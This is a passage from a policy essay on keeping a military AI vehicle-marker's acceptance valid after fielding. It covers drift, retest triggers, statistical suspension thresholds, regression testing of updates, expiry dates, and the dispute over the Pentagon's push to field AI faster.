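A commander may object that a narrow scope will prevent the unit from using the marker when it is most needed. Delay can also lead to deaths. In a 2025 speech quoted by Military Times, Secretary Hegseth made this case for American procurement in general: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk."

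For the marker, though, the narrow scope lets the army act quickly. It already has the evidence for clear daylight. To demonstrate 90% detection at dusk, it would need a better model and then about 290 more vehicles, if the new model detected 95% of them. Waiting for a statement that covers everything would leave the analysts without the marker in the meantime. The statement also helps in an emergency. A commander who knows from it that the marker found 24 of 40 vehicles in dust or at dusk can decide that a poor aid is better than none, and can post a second analyst. The objection does hold if permission for such a use takes weeks, because units will then ignore the statement. The army should name an officer who can approve a temporary exception within an hour, and who records it.

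Caveats often do shift blame. "Users must verify all outputs" protects whoever wrote it and gives analysts an impossible job. After an ambush, an official could point to that sentence and say that the analyst broke the rules. A limit is fair if the user can check it and has the time and means to obey it. "Do not use the marker when the sun is less than ten degrees above the horizon" meets that standard, but "use with caution" is too vague to check.

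The ban on reporting a road clear from the marker's output alone is fair only if the unit gives analysts time to watch the video or sends a second drone. If the commander expects an answer in two minutes, analysts will have to break the rule. JSP 936 states that responsibility for an AI system's behaviour doesn't lie solely with its operator, so before signing, the authority should check that the unit can follow each limit.

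Suppliers may also try to shift blame by adding disclaimers to their manuals. As Goussac and Boulanin point out, the contract determines who is accountable for certain risks and failures, so the army has to settle the supplier's share in the contract. In the acceptance statement, the director accepts the risk in the first person and gives a reason. If a patrol later meets a truck that the marker missed in clear daylight, an investigator will find the name of the analyst on duty and also the director's name under the decision to accept that risk.

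## Keeping an acceptance valid after fielding

The director's permission to use the vehicle marker runs from 1 December 2026 to 31 May 2027. The statement will not change during those six months, but the software, the landscape and the enemy's habits may come to differ from what the testers saw. The army needs to notice such changes and to have agreed in advance how to respond.

### How an acceptance goes out of date

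An update is the easiest cause to notice, because someone usually has to install it. But if the army rents the software and the supplier runs the model on its own computers, the supplier could replace it overnight without the army having to install anything. In GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a review of 13 purchases by four American agencies, officials described buying AI as a service, with the supplier providing outputs on an ongoing basis. The contract for such a service should require the supplier to give notice of every change and keep the old version available for a while.

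The marker can also perform worse without being modified, for example when a harvest leaves pale stubble in a field, a new make of truck becomes common, or grit scratches the camera lens. Such changes over time in a system's inputs or behaviour are called drift, and they make earlier test results less informative.

Enemies tend to adapt in ways that exploit the marker's weaknesses. If the unit keeps finding convoys by day, the convoys will start to travel at dusk. The marker could still detect 97% of vehicles in clear daylight while half the traffic moves at dusk, when the army never accepted it for use. A check confined to clear daylight would not reveal this, so someone also has to check when and where the convoys now travel.

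A system can be put to a new use without any change to its software. A staff officer might start using the marker's counts to decide which roads to shell. Detection would be as good as before, but the lawyer's finding wouldn't cover this use.

### Setting triggers before fielding

A trigger is a measurement or event that requires the unit to limit its use of a system or retest it. The army should choose its triggers before fielding, because afterwards the analysts will depend on the marker and everyone will have a reason to explain away a month of poor results.

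Both rulebooks require this planning. In Manual 5000.101, the US Department of Defense requires programme managers to write a post-deployment plan that includes the criteria for renewed operational testing. The test strategy must list the measures that testers will need to re-evaluate as sensors, data feeds and threats change, and test organisations must enable "timely detection of data drift". In JSP 936, the UK Ministry of Defence requires monitoring of the operational environment, to make sure the system stays within its operational design domain (paragraph 179), and of the AI's performance (paragraph 180). Neither paragraph sets a monitoring frequency beyond requiring that it be appropriate, so the project has to choose one and defend it.

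The army's list might look like this.

| Trigger | First response | Needed before normal use resumes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New model file | Keep using the old one | Test of old and new behaviour |
| New camera | Don't use the marker with it | Flights with both cameras |
| Alerts per 1,000 images double or halve | Check a sample within a week | A good result from that check |
| Too many misses in a monthly check | Suspend use | A known cause and a good second check |
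| Enemy captures a laptop | A second analyst watches the full video | New tests against attack |
| Someone proposes a new use | Refuse for now | Legal and mission assessment |

The trigger for alerts is an indirect check on the inputs. The marker raises about 25 alerts per 1,000 images on the quiet road, and a laptop can count them without anyone knowing which are correct. The laptop can also record brightness and height. These measurements are easy to collect and available the same day, but they only indicate where the army should look. Alerts may double because a village has opened a market, which is a nuisance, or because a damaged lens makes the marker flag vehicles that aren't there and miss real ones.

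### How many misses should suspend use

Checking the marker's boxes reveals false alerts but not missed vehicles, so to measure performance, someone has to find vehicles without the marker's help. Each month, an analyst could watch randomly chosen daylight video with the boxes switched off and mark 100 vehicles. A colleague would confirm that each one is a vehicle, and a computer would count how many had no box. The analyst should take only one vehicle from each clip so that a single convoy behind a wall can't decide the result.

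The army then has to choose how many confirmed misses in 100 checked vehicles will suspend use. The binomial formula shows that 11 is a poor choice, even though it is the first number that puts the measured rate below the army's 90% criterion.

| Misses that suspend use | False alarm: marker still detects 97.2% | Suspended if it detects 90% | Suspended if it detects 85% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
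| 6 | 6% | 94% | 99.8% |
| 8 | 0.7% | 79% | 99% |
| 10 | 0.05% | 55% | 94% |
| 11 | 0.01% | 42% | 90% |

With a trigger of 11, a marker whose detection rate had dropped to 90% would stay in use more often than not. A trigger of six would catch it nearly every time, but would also have a 31% chance of suspending a sound marker at least once over six monthly checks. Eight is a reasonable compromise, with a false alarm in about one check in 146 and a 4% chance of at least one during the whole permission.

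Those figures assume that the marker's true detection rate in clear daylight is the 97.2% that the testers measured. The true rate could be as low as 95%, which the army would still accept, and a trigger of eight would then suspend the marker in about one check in eight. That is acceptable if the army can lift a mistaken suspension quickly. It might require five misses or fewer in a fresh 100 before use resumes. A marker that detects 97.2% would meet that condition 94% of the time, and one that detects 90% only about 6%.

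These checks take more analyst time than they seem to. Unaided analysts find about 67 vehicles in 11 hours of quiet-road video, so finding 100 takes more than 16 hours. That is bearable once a month but probably not once a week. The analysts also overlook about a third of the vehicles, which does no harm unless they and the marker tend to miss the same ones. If both miss trucks under nets, for example, those trucks never enter the count and the marker looks better than it is.

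### Testing an update on old and new behaviour

Suppose the supplier retrains the marker on video shot at dusk and sends release 2.4. Paragraph 172 of JSP 936 requires tests of both existing and new behaviour after an update, partly to detect catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses something it had learned while learning something else. Engineers call repeating old tests on a new version regression testing.

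The army plays the original 400 vehicles through both releases.

| Conditions | Vehicles | Release 2.3 | Release 2.4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clear daylight | 360 | 350 | 339 |
| Dust or dusk | 40 | 24 | 36 |
| All | 400 | 374 | 375 |

The total has gone up by one and the new release passes the 90% criterion, but it has become worse in clear daylight. Because both releases were tested on the same vehicles, the army can compare their results vehicle by vehicle. In daylight, release 2.4 missed 15 vehicles that the old release had found, and found four that the old release had missed. If the two releases were equally good in daylight, the new one would do worse on at least 15 of those 19 vehicles only about 1% of the time. Somebody should check what the 15 missed vehicles have in common. If they are all white vans, for example, the army will know that the new release is worse at detecting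 white vans.

The improvement at dusk is promising but unproven, since 36 out of 40 gives a lower 95% bound of about 79%. Until it has more evidence, the army can keep release 2.3 for daylight and ask the supplier for a model that doesn't get worse on white vans. It should also add new video to the test set, because the supplier may by now be tuning its models to the existing videos.

A computer can run this comparison overnight, which weakens the complaint that testing every update takes too long. The US Department of Defense tells test organisations to automate as much regression testing as possible and to identify how changes in performance relate to earlier tests. The comparison is harder for agents because the same version gives different results from run to run. Richard and colleagues point out that testers then have to compare the spread of results across many runs instead of looking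 for identical answers.

### Limiting, withdrawing and accepting again

The unit could respond with a suspension, but it could also lower the maximum height, add a second analyst, or go back to an earlier version. The American manual requires test organisations to support automated alerts, ways to disengage a fielded system, and a return to earlier versions or safer modes.

Going back to the previous release helps only if the update caused the problem. If the enemy has changed its camouflage, the older release 2.3 will probably do as badly as 2.4. The unit also needs the old file, a laptop that can still run it, and an acceptance for it that hasn't expired. If an agent retains memory, reloading the old software may leave the memories that caused the problem in place.

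Any analyst on shift should be able to stop using the marker, but only the accepting authority should be able to lift a suspension, because a mistaken restart may lead to the loss of a patrol, while a mistaken stop loses only some hours of work. The analysts also need practice working without the marker, or the commander will hesitate to take it away.

The authority can accept a changed system without repeating all the original work. Paragraph 181 of JSP 936 requires procedures that keep behaviour acceptable when someone modifies an AI and that manage any change in risk. The assurance case helps the army decide how much work this takes by checking which of its claims the change affects. Retraining the model affects the claims about detection and remaining risk, and perhaps the comparison with unaided analysts, but probably not the lawyer's finding that counting traffic needs no weapons review.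 With a new use, the detection results may still hold while the legal and mission evidence no longer applies. The authority then signs a new statement with a new configuration record, and withdraws the old statement so that two sets of limits don't circulate.

Sometimes a fielded AI system should be retired. GAO describes continuous monitoring as a phase of a system's life that can lead to its retirement or return it to an earlier phase.

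### Expiry dates and named owners

Triggers respond only to changes that somebody thought to measure. An expiry date covers other changes, because the authority has to review the acceptance even if every figure seems normal.

The date when permission ends should follow from the test evidence. If the army filmed its test video in autumn, it has no results for summer vegetation and dust, which is a good reason for permission to end on 31 May. A standard three-year period would have no such basis. Very short periods are also a problem, because an official who renews forty permissions a month will stop reading them.

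Renewal can rest on better evidence than the original acceptance did. By the end of May, six monthly checks will have covered 600 daylight vehicles, compared with 360 in the original test, all from places where the unit flies.

Some uncertainty will remain after any amount of testing. For example, nobody can film camouflage nets that the enemy has not yet bought. To manage this uncertainty, an acceptance needs the expiry conditions and named owner that Richard and colleagues propose, with precedents in fields such as aviation, medicine and finance. For the nets, the owner might be the unit's intelligence officer, who would read patrol reports each month for signs of new camouflage. The owner needs the power to order an extra check or suspend the marker.

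The army should assign the duty to a post and record who holds it, because officers move on. The handover notes should include the open question and the latest answer to it.

### The dispute over speed

This work takes time, and the US military's leaders want new AI to reach its users sooner. On 9 January 2026 the Department of War (2026) issued its *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, a memorandum that requires the Pentagon's AI office to arrange with suppliers for the latest models to be in use within 30 days of public release. Future purchases must treat this as a primary criterion. The memorandum lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" to remove, and creates a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by statute.

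The board can't waive the laws on testing major weapon programmes, but the requirements for triggers and drift detection come from the department's own manual. Under that manual, only the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation can grant exceptions for programmes on the oversight list, and the memorandum doesn't settle how this fits with the board's power to waive requirements. The board may have little to waive for the models with the 30-day deadline, since the manual excludes generative AI.

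Defenders of the strategy argue that delay also kills people. The memorandum says that moving too slowly is a greater risk than "imperfect alignment" (models that don't behave quite as intended). In a speech reported by Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Secretary Hegseth said that barriers in testing and contracting are "now treated as operational risks". The strategy measures success through continuous experiments in the field, with feedback from operators within days. Two officials made a similar case in October for Project Agincourt, a programme to speed up the adoption of autonomous and robotic systems. In their letter, quoted by MeriTalk, they wrote that the new systems "will not be declared ready on paper" and that competitions, exercises and combat performance will determine which systems grow.

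The case against the old process has merit. War on the Rocks, which is critical of the strategy, still calls the removal of many non-statutory barriers long overdue and reports that a single security authorisation can take 12 to 18 months. By then a supplier may have replaced its model several times.

Whether to field an update before testing it depends largely on how soon someone would notice a failure. Suppose an update to the marker has a 90% chance of working, which would let the unit find three more vehicles a day, and a 10% chance of a fault that would make it find 20 fewer. If the army tested the update for 60 days first, the unit would miss an average of 0.9 × 3 × 60 = 162 vehicles that it could have found with the update. If the army fielded the update at once, the unit would miss an average of 0.1 × 20 = 2 vehicles for each day that a fault went unnoticed. Assuming a test would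 catch the fault, immediate fielding is better only if the unit would notice the fault within 81 days.

The monthly check would almost certainly detect a fault that large, so a force with good monitoring can move faster. The calculation also treats every loss as a vehicle overlooked on a road, but a munition that selects its own targets could do irreversible harm in a single day.

Critics answer that the Pentagon is speeding up without the means to notice problems. War on the Rocks argues that if nobody has worked out where a model fails, operators learn not to trust it and then bypass it, so haste can also slow adoption. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 made assurance one of its four pillars but neither named a responsible office nor directed funding for the work. The department also missed its July deadline for demonstrating its priority AI projects and has made no statement about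 their status.

Thirty days can be enough time for useful testing. Testing a language model for four uses, with 299 cases each, takes about 1,200 expert judgments. At 15 minutes a case, eight people could finish in a working week. They could do this for every new model if eight experts with the right clearances were available and had no other work. The test wouldn't include an exercise with a real staff under pressure, which takes longer to arrange, but it would find many of the failures that critics fear.

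GAO took a position between the two camps in a December 2025 report on weapon testing. It recommended that the department's policies require testers to join programmes early, test in repeated short rounds and gather users' views throughout. The department agreed fully with seven of the 13 recommendations and partly with five. According to an August 2026 letter from two members of Congress (Office of Senator Warren, 2026), the department and the armed services had not addressed any of the recommendations.

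### The Pentagon's test office after the cuts

According to the same letter, Congress created the Director's office in 1983 after scandals that included the M16's malfunctions in Vietnam. In May 2025 Secretary Hegseth ordered the office to shed functions he called redundant and non-essential, and estimated that this would save $300 million a year. He cut its authorised civilian posts from 126, of which 106 were filled, to 30, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). The drop in overseen programmes from 265 to 173 followed four years in which the number stayed between 237 and 266, GAO reported in June 2026.

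As a rough measure of load, there were about two programmes per civilian post before the cuts, nearly six at the lowest point and nearly four after the partial recovery to 45 posts. The post counts include administrators and exclude military staff, so the trend is more informative than the exact figures. The recovery was uneven. By January 2026 the cyber team was back to nine of its ten posts, while the land warfare team had five of its former 19.

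The staff who assess individual programmes told GAO that they had been given more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They also had trouble accessing test data for about two months when work on a support contract stopped. Some feared that the armed services could use a fast-track pathway to avoid operational and live-fire testing. GAO also found that the changes had streamlined some processes.

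Some of this evidence comes from people whose colleagues had just lost their jobs and who had reasons to stress the harm. Military Times noted the lack of a confirmed case, but that is only mildly reassuring, because undocumented faults are hard for auditors to find.

The cuts directly affect acceptances already in force. Retesting a fielded system requires people who remember the earlier tests and can access the data. A small office will tend to spend its time on the next production decision, which has a set date, and leave the unit using a fielded system to deal with any slow decline in its performance.

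### What combat use can show

Combat exposes a system to conditions a test range can't provide, such as an enemy who is really trying, exhausted operators, broken radio links and weeks of dirt. It revealed stoppages in the M16 that the acceptance tests had not, and no army should ignore such evidence.

A soldier knows at once when a rifle jams, but an analyst whose marker misses a truck just sees an empty road. Suppose 100 vehicles use the quiet road each day and the marker's detection rate there falls from 97% to 80%. Its log will contain 80 correct alerts a day instead of 97, and the commander may conclude that the enemy has sent fewer vehicles. False alerts leave a record because an analyst has to dismiss them, but a miss goes unrecorded unless something else reveals it, such as an ambush on a road that the analysts had reported clear.

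Field use therefore makes a system look better than it is unless someone looks for the misses. The January strategy bases later funding mainly on how much people use an AI system and on its effect on missions. Usage is easy to count, but officers may use a tool heavily because it is quick and never learn what it left out. War on the Rocks points out that even after Maven's heavy use against Iran, nobody outside the programme can say whether the software has caught up with human analysts since the 2024 figures.

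A second source can help estimate the failures nobody noticed. Suppose analysts with the marker report 80 vehicles in a week, and a roadside radar detects 50, of which the analysts also reported 40. The analysts therefore found 80% of the radar's vehicles. If that share holds for all traffic, about 80 ÷ 0.8 = 100 vehicles passed. Ten of them appeared only on the radar, and about ten more escaped both. The method assumes the two sources miss vehicles independently. A camouflage net that hides a truck from both would make the estimate too low, so the army should pick a second source that works as differently as possible from the first.

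The army can also use its own trucks, whose routes it knows from navigation records, and count how often the marker found them. This costs almost nothing, but the results may not hold for the enemy's trucks.

The supplier can even make the marker worse by retraining it on combat video. If analysts labelled the frames with the marker's help, every truck that both they and the marker missed will enter the training data as empty road. The next release will then be trained to ignore such trucks, and a regression test that uses the same labels won't show the error. Someone who hasn't seen the marker's boxes should label at least part of the new video.

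Frequent model replacement weakens field evidence further. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 1,000 target suggestions are wrong, a force needs about 3,000 independent suggestions, all checked and found correct. A large campaign can produce that many in three days, but investigators may need months to establish what each target was. If the unit receives a new model every few weeks, their findings will describe one it no longer uses.
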